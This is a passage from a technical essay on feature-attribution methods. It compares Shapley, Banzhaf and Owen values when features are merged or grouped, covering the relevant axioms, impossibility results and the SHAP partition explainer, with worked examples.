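The reason is that the merged games determine the original one. With three players there are three pairs to merge, and each merger produces a two-player game whose solution we know. Write M₁₂ for the value of the player made from 1 and 2, and likewise for the other pairs. By 2-efficiency, φ₁ + φ₂ = M₁₂, φ₁ + φ₃ = M₁₃ and φ₂ + φ₃ = M₂₃. These equations have one solution, in which

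φ₁ = (M₁₂ + M₁₃ − M₂₃)/2,

and the formulas for the other two players have the same form.

For example, take x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with all features at 1 and a baseline of zeros. The merged feature gets 5/2 if we merge x₁ and x₂, 2 if we merge x₁ and x₃, and 1 if we merge x₂ and x₃. The equations give 7/4 for x₁, 3/4 for x₂ and 1/4 for x₃, which are the Banzhaf values we found earlier by adding dividends. In the model where at least two of three conditions must hold, every merged pair gets 1, so each condition gets 1/2. The total is 3/2, although the output is 1.

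Merging any two players in a four-player game gives a three-player game, which we have just solved. The same argument extends to larger numbers of players, one player at a time. Casajus and colleagues write out this induction.

2-efficiency doesn't determine a value unless the values for two-player games are also fixed. For example, a rule that gives each of n players v(N)/2ⁿ⁻¹, whatever they contribute, satisfies 2-efficiency, because two players together get v(N)/2ⁿ⁻², which is what the merged player gets. Some two-player rules can't be extended to larger games. Casajus considers a rule that gives each player the full dividend of the pair. It extends to three players, but with four players, different mergers imply different values for the same player, 1/2 and 0 in his example. He proves that an extension exists if the two-player rule doesn't depend on the players' names and its total payoff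 depends only on what the two are worth together.

### Why the probability has to be one half

In the Banzhaf value, each of the other features is present with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. To see why this probability must be 1/2, we can replace it with a general probability p. *The Prediction value* (2013) calls the resulting values binomial semivalues.

Take two features i and j, and fix a coalition S of the remaining features. When i joins, j is absent with probability 1 − p and present with probability p. The expected marginal contribution of i is therefore

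(1 − p)[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + p[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})],

and that of j is

(1 − p)[v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] + p[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i})].

If we set p to 1/2 and add the two expressions, v(S ∪ {i}) appears once with a factor of 1/2 and once with −1/2, so it cancels, and so does v(S ∪ {j}). The sum is v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of the merged feature. This holds for every S, so it also holds for the average over all S, and the Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency.

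For other values of p, the sum of the two contributions is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S) + (2p − 1)D(S),

where D(S) is the interaction between i and j when S is present, as in the previous section. If p is above 1/2, each feature usually finds the other already there, and the two together get credit for more than their whole interaction. If p is below 1/2, they get credit for less than the whole. Only p = 1/2 makes the extra term vanish for every game.

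The Shapley value averages over all values of p between 0 and 1. Suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. When a feature arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p. Casajus and colleagues prove the equivalence by integrating the probability of each coalition over p, which gives the factorial weights in the Shapley formula.

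With only two features, S is always empty and D(∅) doesn't depend on p. The errors for p below 1/2 then exactly cancel those for p above 1/2, and the Shapley value passes the test. With a third feature, the errors may not cancel, because the expected interaction between i and j can depend on p. In the model that requires conditions A, B and C, for instance, A and B interact only if C is present, which is more likely when p is high.

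| Probability p that each other feature is present | A alone | A and B, summed | AB, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 9/16 | 9/8 | 3/4 |
| Average over all p (Shapley) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

For any p, A gets p² because both of the other conditions must be present, while AB gets p because only C must be present. Merging raises the pair's total by 1/8 at p = 1/4 but lowers it by 3/8 at p = 3/4. The losses outweigh the gains, so the pair's Shapley value falls by 1/6.

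### Who showed that the Shapley value fails

Patel and colleagues cite Lehrer for the result that Shapley values change when features are merged. Lehrer's theorems are about the Banzhaf value, but the Shapley result follows from them. The Shapley value satisfies additivity, dummy and symmetry, and it differs from the Banzhaf value once there are three players, so by Theorem B it must violate the merging axiom in some game. Reversing the signs in that game gives another in which merging raises the pair's value.

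The corollary doesn't specify which games these are or how large the effect is. One example is enough to show that the Shapley value fails, without a uniqueness theorem. Harsanyi had already described one in 1977, the joint-bargaining paradox from the previous section.

Lehrer proved that changing the weights in the Shapley formula can't solve the problem, except by turning it into the Banzhaf formula. Researchers have proposed many other ways to average marginal contributions. Beta Shapley values, for instance, have two parameters that shift the weight between small and large coalitions. Game theorists call all such averages probabilistic values. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* notes that the Banzhaf value is the only probabilistic value that satisfies 2-efficiency.

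### Fewer axioms

Later authors found that Lehrer had assumed more than he needed. The first assumption they removed was additivity. Nowak's *On an axiomatization of the Banzhaf value without the additivity axiom* (1997) replaced it with a condition from Young (1985): a player that makes the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same value in both. Young had used this condition to characterise the Shapley value. Nowak proved that only the Banzhaf value satisfies it together with the 2-efficiency, symmetry and dummy axioms.

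Without additivity, however, it matters whether we require 2-efficiency or only the merging axiom. Nowak's counterexample gives each player its smallest marginal contribution to any coalition. This rule satisfies symmetry, dummy, Young's condition and the merging axiom. The merging axiom holds because a merged pair joining a coalition contributes what one member adds and then what the other adds after it, and neither amount can be below that member's minimum. But the rule violates 2-efficiency because merging can bring a strict gain. If an output of 1 requires both A and B, each gets 0 separately, while the merged player gets 1. The argument from v to −v fails for this rule because changing the sign turns a player's smallest contribution into its largest.

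Casajus then showed that Nowak needed only two of his four axioms. On the set of all games, the Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies dummy and 2-efficiency. This result, which Casajus published in 2012, also makes symmetry redundant in both of Lehrer's theorems. It contradicted his own claim, in an earlier paper, that none of the axioms in his characterisation was superfluous.

The proof relies on Remark 3, so it only has to find the values for two players. Consider the game whose output requires both A and B. Symmetry would immediately give each player 1/2. To manage without it, Casajus's argument brings in a third player, C, and starts from the model that requires all three. Call the unknown values in that model a, b and c:

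- Merging C into A leaves the game that requires both A and B, in which A now gets a + c.
- Merging C into B leaves the same game, in which B gets b + c.
- Merging A and B in that game leaves a single player, which gets 1 by the dummy axiom. So a + b + 2c = 1.

The same argument works with A or B as the extra player instead of C, which gives 2a + b + c = 1 and a + 2b + c = 1. Together with the equation from C, these have only one solution, a = b = c = 1/4. In the game that requires A and B, each of them therefore gets 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

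If A and B differ, the proof needs one more player. Suppose A is worth 3 alone, B is worth 1 alone, and the two together are worth 6. We can split off part of A as a separate player D that adds 2 to every coalition it joins. By the dummy axiom, D gets 2. Without D, A and B are each worth 1 alone and 4 together. We again bring in C, so that any one or two of A, B and C are worth 1 and all three are worth 4. The same three equations, now with 4 on the right-hand side, give each of them 1. Merging C into A gives A 2, and merging D back into A raises this to 4. A and B merged would get 6, so B gets 2. These are the Banzhaf values, which equal each player's stand-alone worth plus half of the dividend of 2.

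Casajus also proved that 2-efficiency makes a player's value independent of its name, even without the dummy axiom. Suppose we add a player k to any game, where k has no effect on any coalition's worth. Merging k with i restores the original game, so i's value there must equal the sum of the values that i and k had in the larger game. If the merged player is named k instead, its value is the same sum. Renaming a player therefore doesn't change its value, and two players with identical roles must get the same amount.

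Dummy and 2-efficiency are not enough to single out the Banzhaf value on simple games, which matters for explanations of yes-or-no decisions. Casajus's counterexample is a rule that satisfies both axioms on all simple games. It uses the Banzhaf value if all the features together are worth 1, and gives every feature zero if they are worth 0, that is, if the decision is the same as at the baseline. Suppose the first feature alone changes a decision from 0 to 1, the second alone does nothing, and the two together leave it at 0. The Banzhaf values are 1/2 and −1/2, but Casajus's rule gives both features zero. Adding the transfer axiom or Young's condition excludes this rule.

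Some later characterisations keep the number of players fixed. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance*, require that moving some worth from one coalition to another does not change the values of players who belong to both. Again, only the Banzhaf value satisfies both this requirement and the dummy axiom.

The Shapley value does not satisfy this condition. With three features, suppose we lower the worth of {A} by 1 and raise the worth of {A, B} by 1. A's contribution to the empty coalition falls by 1 and its contribution to {B} rises by 1. The Banzhaf weights are 1/4 for both, so the changes cancel. The Shapley weights are 1/3 and 1/6, so A's value falls by 1/6. Anyone who prefers the Shapley value has to accept that a contribution's weight should depend on the size of the coalition the feature joins.

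### Efficiency or 2-efficiency

No value can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and 2-efficiency together. In the previous section's model, which requires conditions A, B and C, efficiency and symmetry give A and B a total of 2/3 before they merge and 1/2 afterwards. Dropping symmetry doesn't help, because Casajus's result about names implies that every 2-efficient value is symmetric. Efficiency and 2-efficiency are therefore incompatible for any rule that covers games of all sizes.

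Slightly more is possible if the players who collude both stay in the game, as in the proxy and association agreements from the previous section. Collusion neutrality requires that such agreements leave the pair's total unchanged. According to van den Brink's *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes* (2009), exactly one rule combines it with efficiency and symmetry: equal division, which gives each of n players v(N)/n. Two players then have 2/n of the output before and after they collude. If they merged into one player, their share would fall to 1/(n − 1), so equal division isn't 2-efficient. It is also useless as an explanation, because a feature that the model ignores gets as much as any other.

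Suppose we insist that players who add nothing get nothing, and drop symmetry. Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proved that no rule satisfies this requirement together with efficiency and collusion neutrality. Cho and Ju give a short proof for association agreements, in which either player can bring in the other. With three players, it starts from three games:

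- the output requires A and B, and C has no effect;
- the output requires A and C, and B has no effect;
- the output requires all three.

If B and C associate, all three games become the same game, in which a coalition needs A and at least one of B and C. By collusion neutrality, the combined value of B and C must therefore be the same in all three original games. This total equals B's value in the first game, where C gets nothing, and C's value in the second, where B gets nothing.

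We can repeat the comparison with A and C associating, and then with A and B. Each time, two players from different two-condition games have the same value. Let x be the value of B in the game that requires A and B, which equals the value of C in the game that requires A and C. Let y and z be the common values of the other two matched pairs. The two necessary players in each game must divide an output of 1, so x + y = 1, x + z = 1 and y + z = 1. All three values are therefore 1/2.

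In the game that requires all three conditions, every pair has a total of 1/2. Each player therefore gets 1/4, as under the Banzhaf value, and the attributions add up to 3/4 of the output, whereas efficiency requires them to add up to all of it.

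## What the Banzhaf value keeps fixed under merging, and what it does not

No rule can satisfy both efficiency and 2-efficiency, and Patel and colleagues give up efficiency. They argue that treating two features as one, with the model unchanged, should not change how an explanation describes the features. They base their method on this requirement, and it covers interactions as well as single features.

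### An index built on merging

A list of single-feature scores can't show what features do in combination. For example, Patel and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to classify a film review containing the phrase "not a bad movie", and then explained its prediction. The words "not" and "bad" had little importance individually but a strong positive interaction.

The Banzhaf interaction index measures such effects. For two features i and j, it is the average of D(T), the interaction between i and j when T is present, over all coalitions T of the other features. For a set S of any size, the index is

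I(S) = 1/2^(n − |S|) × Σ m(S, T), with the sum over all coalitions T that share no member with S, where

m(S, T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L), with the sum over all L contained in S.

If S is a single feature, m(S, T) is its marginal contribution to T, and I(S) is its Banzhaf value. Dividends simplify this formula too. A dividend on a coalition R contributes d(R)/2^(|R| − |S|) to the index of every set S inside R. In the model that requires conditions A, B and C, the index is therefore 1 for all three together, 1/2 for each pair and 1/4 for each condition alone. (For a pair in the function cx₁x₂x₃, Patel and colleagues give c, but their formula yields c/2.)

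They prove that this is the only index that satisfies four axioms:

- Symmetry: renaming the features doesn't change the scores.
- Generalized 2-efficiency: if m replaces i and j, then I(S ∪ {m}) in the merged game equals I(S ∪ {i}) + I(S ∪ {j}) in the original game, for every set S of other features.
- Limit condition: the index of the set of all features is its dividend.
- Monotonicity: if m(S, T) is at least as large in one game as in another for every T, and larger for some T, then S has a higher index in the first game. If m(S, T) is the same in both games for every T, so is the index.

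When S is empty, the second axiom is Lehrer's 2-efficiency. Grabisch and Roubens characterised the index in 1999. Patel and colleagues replace three of the 1999 axioms (linearity, dummy and a recursive property) with monotonicity.

As in Lehrer's theorem, the merging axiom is the main constraint on the index. If a game has a single dividend of size c, on all n features, the limit condition gives the full set an index of c, and by merging and symmetry each missing feature halves the index. The merging axiom and the limit condition are in fact enough to determine the index of every set of two or more features, and the other axioms are needed only for single features. With three features, for instance, the three possible mergers give three equations for the indices of the three pairs, as in Lehrer's Remark 3.

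Patel and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't involve merging. Suppose we approximate v with a polynomial of degree k, weighting errors on all 2ⁿ coalitions equally. The coefficients of the degree-k terms in the best approximation are then Banzhaf interaction indices. With k = 1, they are the Banzhaf values. In the three-condition model, the best linear approximation is −1/4 plus 1/4 for each condition that holds. When all three hold, it gives 1/2 instead of the model's output of 1, because it also has to fit the other seven coalitions.

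### Parsers, birds and a census model

Patel and colleagues' main example of merging comes from text. Before a model can classify a sentence, a parser has to split it into pieces. One parser might keep "isn't" whole, while another splits it into "is" and "n't". They say that their merging axiom makes the scores of "is" and "n't" add up to the score of "isn't".

Their second example is about features that are expensive to collect once a model is in use. Since birds generally fly, a form might ask one question and use the answer for both "is a bird" and "can fly". A footnote lists ostriches, emus, penguins and cassowaries as exceptions. For a penguin, the form would give the model a false value, which changes the input, so the axiom doesn't apply.

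Patel and colleagues measured what happens when an index violates the axiom. They trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data contain education twice, once as a category and once as the corresponding number. They calculated how each education column interacts with marital status and with capital gain, then repeated the calculation after merging the two columns. They used the Shapley interaction index, which averages the same interactions D(T) but gives every coalition size the same total weight.

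For one person, the interactions with marital status were −0.032 for the category and 0.123 for the number, which add up to 0.091, while the merged feature's interaction was 0.161. For another person, the sum was 0.126 and the merged value was 0.23. In all ten comparisons in the paper, the merged value was further from zero than the sum. These gaps must come from interactions among at least four features, because under the Shapley interaction index the merged value equals the sum when interactions involve at most three.

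The experiment shows that the gaps can be large in an ordinary model, but ten comparisons at sampled points can't establish how common large gaps are. The paper gives no matching figures for the Banzhaf index, but the axiom guarantees that its gap is zero.

### The features outside the pair

The axiom does not constrain the value of a feature that stays out of the merger. In the three-condition model, merging A and B keeps their total Banzhaf value at 1/2 but doubles C's value from 1/4 to 1/2. C affects the output only if A and B are both present. The probability of this is 1/4 when a separate coin toss decides whether each is present, and rises to 1/2 after the merger because one toss decides for both.

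A dividend d(T) on a coalition T that contains i, j and k contributes d(T)/2^(|T| − 1) to k's Banzhaf value before i and j merge, and twice as much afterwards. The merger therefore changes k's value by the sum of d(T)/2^(|T| − 1) over all such T, which is a quarter of the three-way interaction index I({i, j, k}).

The Shapley value also changes for third features, by d(T)/(|T|(|T| − 1)) for each such coalition T. This change is smaller than the Banzhaf change if T has three, four or five members, and larger if it has six or more. In the three-condition model, C gains 1/6 under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf, so switching to the Banzhaf value makes the effect of this merger on C worse.

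The same problem affects the parser example, which involves two mergers. Suppose a sentence gets a score of 1 only if all four pieces, "is", "n't", "absolut" and "ely", are present. Each piece then has a Banzhaf value of 1/8, so "is" and "n't" together have 1/4. If the parser keeps "isn't" and "absolutely" whole, "isn't" gets 1/2. Merging "is" with "n't" keeps their total at 1/4, but merging "absolut" with "ely" doubles it. The axiom guarantees that a merged pair keeps its total only if the rest of the sentence stays split as it was.

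### Groups of three or more

Suppose we merge a whole group of features, c of which belong to a coalition T. Before the merger, each of these c features receives a share of d(T)/2^(|T| − 1), so together they receive c shares. After the merger, T has |T| − c + 1 players, and the merged feature receives d(T)/2^(|T| − c), which equals 2^(c − 1) of the old shares. The two totals are equal when c is 1 or 2, but the merged feature receives four shares instead of three when c is 3, and 512 instead of 10 when c is 10.

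Merging all three conditions in the three-condition model raises their total Banzhaf value from 3/4 to 1, even if we merge them in two steps and each pairwise merge satisfies 2-efficiency. Merging A and B gives AB a value of 1/2, the sum of their values, but also raises C's value from 1/4 to 1/2. Merging AB with C then gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

The change for any three features is therefore also a quarter of their three-way interaction index, which can be negative. In the model where at least two of three conditions must hold, the index is −2, and merging all three features reduces their total from 3/2 to 1.

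In larger games, it can be very hard to tell whether merging three players helps them. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) studies games where each player has a weight and a coalition is worth 1 if its total weight reaches a quota. Deciding whether a merger raises the players' total Banzhaf value is PP-complete, even for three players of equal weight. PP is a class of computational problems that contains NP and that theorists believe is far larger. Merging two players never raises their total Banzhaf value.

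The earlier loan model shows the practical effect. It checks income and an identity document, and requires either all of the document's columns to be valid or just one.

| Columns for the document | Document, summed Banzhaf value (both models) | Income, if all columns are necessary | Income, if any one is enough | Document, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
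| 3 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 9/512 | 1/512 | 511/512 | 1/2 |

As a single feature, the document gets 1/2 under both values. Splitting the check into two columns leaves the document's total Banzhaf value unchanged, but with nine necessary columns that total falls to less than 0.02, while the summed Shapley value rises to 0.9.

2-efficiency therefore doesn't guarantee that a category's total stays the same when three or more columns are merged. Suppose a category has three equally likely values, red, green and blue, with a yes-or-no column for each. The model outputs 1 for red and 0 otherwise, and the input is red. We use the conditional version of the game, in which a coalition is worth the probability of red given its columns, minus the initial 1/3. The red column alone is worth 2/3. Knowing that the value isn't green raises the probability of red from 1/3 to 1/2, so the green column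 alone is worth 1/6, as is the blue column. Together, the green and blue columns show that the value is red, so they are worth 2/3. The Banzhaf values are 5/12 for red and 1/6 each for green and blue, a total of 3/4. Merged into one feature, the columns get 2/3. The Shapley values add up to 2/3 both before and after the merger, by efficiency, because the category is the model's only input.

When a category is encoded as yes-or-no columns, its summed and merged Banzhaf values agree if the baseline is a real case, because no interaction then involves more than two of the category's columns. For example, a red input and a blue baseline differ only in the red and blue columns, so switching the green column from its baseline value to its input value never changes the output. The summed and merged values also agree if we average over many real cases as baselines. They may not agree if the baseline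 consists of column averages, since the input usually differs from it in every column.

### Rescaling, and games that depend on the units

Banzhaf values can be made efficient by scaling them all to add up to the output, but the scaling factor changes when features merge. In the three-condition model, the values add up to 3/4 before A and B merge and to 1 afterwards. Rescaling gives A and B a total of 2/3 before the merger and 1/2 afterwards, the same totals as the Shapley values. No other correction can prevent such changes, because no efficient rule is 2-efficient.

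The change can be much larger than this. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) describes a family of games in which one dominant player splits in two. With ten players, the dominant one has a weight of 20, the others have 1 each, and the quota is 15. The dominant player decides everything, so its value is 1, with or without rescaling. If it splits into two players with a weight of 10 each, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, so their total is still 1. But the values of the nine small players, which were 0 before the split, now add up to 1.23. After rescaling, the two halves of the dominant player together have only 0.45 of the output. In another family of games from the same paper, splitting a player can almost double its rescaled value.

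2-efficiency also assumes that v stays the same when features merge, which isn't true of every explanation method. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) starts from minimal sets of features whose change can alter a classifier's decision, where minimal means that no smaller set inside the set would do. Holding any member of such a set at its actual value blocks that way of altering the decision, so a coalition gets credit for every minimal set with which it shares a member. The credit for each set is the number of altered inputs it accounts for, divided by the number of minimal sets. The paper applies both the Shapley and the Banzhaf formula to this game.

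Their main example has three features. The minimal sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which account for one, four and two altered inputs, respectively. Since features interact only in pairs, both formulas give the same scores: 5/6 for feature 1, 1/2 for feature 2 and 1 for feature 3. Merging features 1 and 2 gives a feature with a score of 4/3, the sum of their separate scores.

The result is different if we merge the features first and then look for the minimal sets. Changing the merged feature alone can alter the decision, so it forms a minimal set by itself, and no minimal set contains feature 3 any more. Because the merger has changed the game, both formulas now give 1 to the merged feature and 0 to feature 3, which previously had the highest score.

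### Which property matters more

Il Idrissi and colleagues consider efficiency the critical axiom for explanations. In their view, an explanation should start from a quantity someone wants to understand, such as a prediction, and efficiency makes the attributions sum to that quantity. They think the choice of v matters more than the exact division, and would accept any rule that averages marginal contributions over some distribution of orders, or that divides each coalition's dividend among its members by some set of weights.

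This freedom is enough to keep a pair's total fixed under one particular merger. In the three-condition model, we could give A and B 1/4 each and C 1/2. If A and B merge and the output is then divided equally, their total stays at 1/2. But if B and C merge instead, their total falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

Because the Banzhaf value is not efficient, it can also assign zero to every feature when the output to be explained is not zero. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an odd number of three conditions, A, B and C, hold, and all three hold for the input but none at the baseline. A condition adds 1 when it joins no others or both others, and subtracts 1 when it joins only one. All three Banzhaf values are zero, while each Shapley value is 1/3. Merging A and B leaves their total Banzhaf value at zero, as 2-efficiency requires, but raises C's value from 0 to 1. Naudot and colleagues show that Shapley values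 can also all be zero when some coalitions have nonzero worth, but because of efficiency, this can happen only if the output to be explained is zero.

Banzhaf values are less sensitive than Shapley values to errors in v. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) calculates how much such errors can affect the attributions. With ten features, the largest possible ratio of attribution error to error in the worths is 0.06 for the Banzhaf value and 0.45 for the Shapley value. One reason is that the Banzhaf value gives little weight to any single coalition. If v(N) is off by 1, each Banzhaf value changes by 1/512 and each Shapley value by 1/10. But v(N) is also the quantity being explained, so low sensitivity to it isn't purely an advantage.

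Karczmarz and colleagues prefer the Banzhaf value for tree-based models, partly because it is faster to compute and less prone to rounding errors. They cite the argument that efficiency is desirable when people use the scores as numbers, for example in a model that sets insurance premiums, and not just to pick out the top feature. But they object that efficiency requires weights based on orders of arrival, and they see no reason why (man, 40) should differ from (40, man). They add that efficiency is essential for sharing costs but optional in the study of voting power. Explanations can resemble either problem. An applicant who asks where the 40 points on a credit score came from wants the points divided among the features, as in cost sharing, while someone who asks whether a feature could have changed the decision is asking about its voting power.

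*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that efficiency may be undesirable when variables are correlated or interact nonlinearly. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* suggests that 2-efficiency might be desirable when players interact nonlinearly. The choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf values can only matter for interactions among three or more features, since the two agree on pairs. For these larger interactions, the Banzhaf value gives a merged pair the sum of what its two features received separately, but it distributes less than the whole dividend.

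A third position is that attributions should change when the units change. Naudot and colleagues say that the first step is to decide what counts as a player. They recommend merging features only if the group is a real unit, in meaning or in practice, and they hold that different indices suit different questions. None of their seven principles requires invariance under merging, and neither do the properties that Huang and colleagues consider for their scores.

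This position is convincing when the units mean something to the person receiving the explanation. An applicant who has to provide three documents may reasonably count them as three requirements. The position is less convincing for text, where few readers care whether the software split "isn't" in two. Patel and colleagues' original demand that merging should not change the explanation seems right in that case.

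However, no reasonable rule can meet that demand in full. Suppose a rule always gave a merged feature the sum of the two separate values and left every other feature's value unchanged. Merging would then never change the total attribution. We could keep merging until one feature was left, and that feature should get the whole output. The attributions must therefore have added up to the output from the start, so the rule would be both efficient and 2-efficient, which is impossible. Anyone who publishes word-by-word attributions therefore has to state how the parser split the text, whichever value they use.

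## Attribution methods that take the groups as given

No reasonable rule can leave every attribution unchanged under every merger, but a rule can do so for mergers declared in advance. The user sorts the features into groups, such as one for an applicant's documents and one for income, and then applies a rule that treats each group as a unit. Each group's total then does not depend on how many columns the group contains.

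### The group Shapley value

The group Shapley value, as before, is a group's Shapley value in the game between groups, where a set of groups is worth whatever all its features are worth in v. If every feature belongs to exactly one of m groups, the value of a group G is

Φ(G) = Σ a! (m − a − 1)! / m! × (v(Q ∪ G) − v(Q)).

The sum runs over all sets of groups that do not include G. For each set, a is the number of groups and Q contains all their features.

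Since this is the Shapley formula with different players, the group values sum to the output, and two groups with identical roles get equal values. The formula only uses coalitions of whole groups, which greatly reduces the computation. Twenty features in five groups require 32 coalitions instead of more than a million. The drawback is that individual features get no values.

### The Owen value

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a way to fill this gap in 1977. Imagine again that the features arrive in a random order, but allow only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. A feature's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over these orders. For a feature i in a group G with k members, the formula is

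Oᵢ = Σ Σ r! (m − r − 1)! / m! × t! (k − t − 1)! / k! × (v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T)).

The first sum runs over all sets of r other groups, whose features make up Q. The second runs over all sets T of t other members of G. The first weight comes from the random order of the groups and the second from the random order within G.

In the model that requires conditions A, B and C, suppose A and B form a group. Two of the six possible orders, ACB and BCA, are excluded because C separates the pair. In the remaining four (ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA), C comes last twice, and A and B once each. The last feature in each order gets all the credit, so the Owen values are 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C. The pair's total of 1/2 equals its group Shapley value.

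The Owen values of a group's features always add up to the group's Shapley value in the game between groups. The Owen value divides each dividend d(T) equally among the groups that have members in T, and then divides each group's part equally among those members. If T has members in g groups, including c members in G, each of these c features gets d(T)/(gc). Together they get d(T)/g, which is what G gets from this dividend in the game between groups.

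*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a different proof of the same result. It defines an internal game for each group, in which a set of members is worth the Shapley value that the group would get in the game between groups if it contained only those members. The Owen values are the Shapley values of this internal game. By efficiency, they sum to the worth of the full group, which is its group Shapley value.

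The table shows how the choice of groups affects x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with all features at 1 and a baseline of zeros.

| Groups | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature separate (Shapley) | 11/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| x₁ with x₂ | 7/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| x₁ with x₃ | 7/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| x₂ with x₃ | 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

In each of the last three rows, the two grouped features get their Banzhaf values, and the third feature gets the rest of the output. This happens in every game with three features, because the Owen and Banzhaf values both give each member of the pair a quarter of the three-way dividend. The Owen value thus gives the pair the total implied by Lehrer's theorem, and restores efficiency by raising or lowering the third feature's share.

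If we merge a declared pair into one feature, the merged feature gets the sum of their Owen values, and no other feature's value changes. More generally, merging, splitting or recoding columns inside a group changes neither the group's total nor any value outside it, as long as the group still carries the same information. In the loan model that requires a sufficient income and several valid document columns, income always gets 1/2 and the document columns total 1/2.

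The Owen value keeps a group's total fixed when features inside the group are merged, but the shares within the group can change. If the document has three columns, each gets 1/6. Merging two of them leaves two players in the group with 1/4 each, so the pair's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4 while the group's total stays at 1/2. Merging two whole groups can also change their combined total, by the same formula that applies to two features. The impossibility results therefore still hold, and the Owen value avoids them because it keeps totals fixed under only some mergers.

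### The loss of symmetry

Owen value attributions depend on the declared groups. The Owen value doesn't guarantee equal attributions for features in different groups, even if their roles are identical. In the three-condition model, conditions A and C play identical roles, yet A gets 1/4 and C gets 1/2. Two features in the same group still get equal attributions if they make the same marginal contributions, and two groups get equal totals if they have identical roles in the game between groups.

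Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, think this is appropriate for images. A pixel's effect depends on its position and its neighbours, so two pixels rarely make the same contribution to every coalition, and symmetry across the whole image rarely applies.

They also propose a dummy axiom for groups: if a group adds nothing to any set of other groups, all its members get zero. They incorrectly state that the Owen value satisfies this axiom. A counterexample is the model x₁ − x₂ + x₃ with all features at 1, a baseline of zeros, and x₁ grouped with x₂. The group adds nothing because its members cancel out, but their Owen values are 1 and −1. The Owen value satisfies the ordinary dummy axiom instead, which seems preferable here because the model uses both features.

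Banzhaf weights can replace Shapley weights at either stage. The Banzhaf–Owen value uses Banzhaf weights both between and within groups. When a group has three or more members, their values generally don't sum to the group's Banzhaf value. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value uses Banzhaf weights only between groups and divides each group's amount among its members by the Shapley formula. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the members' values then sum to the group's Banzhaf value, though the groups' values need not sum to the output.

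### Groups within groups

Groups can contain smaller groups, as when pixels form a wheel and the wheel is part of a car. A partition tree records this nesting. Its leaves are the features, each branching point joins smaller groups into a larger one, and the root contains all the features. The attribution starts with the whole output at the root and divides it at each branching point, down to the leaves. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that with efficient rules, the values directly below any branching point sum to the value at that point. One calculation therefore gives consistent explanations at every level of detail.

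According to its current documentation, SHAP's partition explainer computes Owen values recursively through a hierarchy of features. Users can supply the hierarchy. If they don't, the explainer uses the clustering built into the masker, the component that hides features from the model.

According to the documentation, the exact running time is quadratic in the number of features if the tree is balanced. For a feature k levels below the root, each of the k neighbouring branches along the path from the root is either entirely present or entirely absent, which gives 2ᵏ combinations. In a balanced tree with n features, k is about log₂ n, so there are about n combinations per feature and n² in total. In a very lopsided tree, k can be almost n, and the running time becomes exponential again.

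The hierarchy has to follow the format of SciPy's clustering module, in which every step joins exactly two clusters, so three groups can never be joined at the same level. In the three-condition model, every tree therefore pairs two conditions first, which gives those two 1/4 each and the third 1/2. With four necessary conditions, a tree that pairs A with B and C with D gives each condition 1/4. A tree that joins A and B, then adds C, then D, gives A and B 1/8 each, C 1/4 and D 1/2.

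The documentation also says that a group of correlated features always gets the credit it would have had as a single unit. This is true if the group forms a branch of the tree and the rest of the tree stays the same, but the amount depends on where the branch is attached. The documentation notes that for linear models the results equal the ordinary Shapley values. The same is true whenever features interact at most in pairs, because each member of a pair gets half of the pair's dividend under any grouping.

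The choice of tree matters a great deal for images. Zhou and colleagues criticise SHAP's default tree, which cuts the image into rectangles and so can split an object or combine it with its background. They build the tree from detected edges and then merge regions step by step. In their tests on five image datasets and one tabular dataset, their method located the relevant regions more precisely than the grid did. ShapBPT, another package from 2026, also computes Owen values over trees that it builds from the image.

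### Groups of dependent features

Miroshnikov and colleagues group features by statistical dependence, mainly for stability. They call an explanation method stable if any two models with nearly the same predictions on real data get nearly the same attributions. They measure the differences in predictions and in attributions as root mean squares over the data.

Whether Shapley values are stable depends on the game. In the conditional version, a feature's attributions never differ by more than the predictions do. The marginal version, which ignores the relationship between known and missing features, has no such limit. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are almost identical, all features average zero, and the model is

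f = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃.

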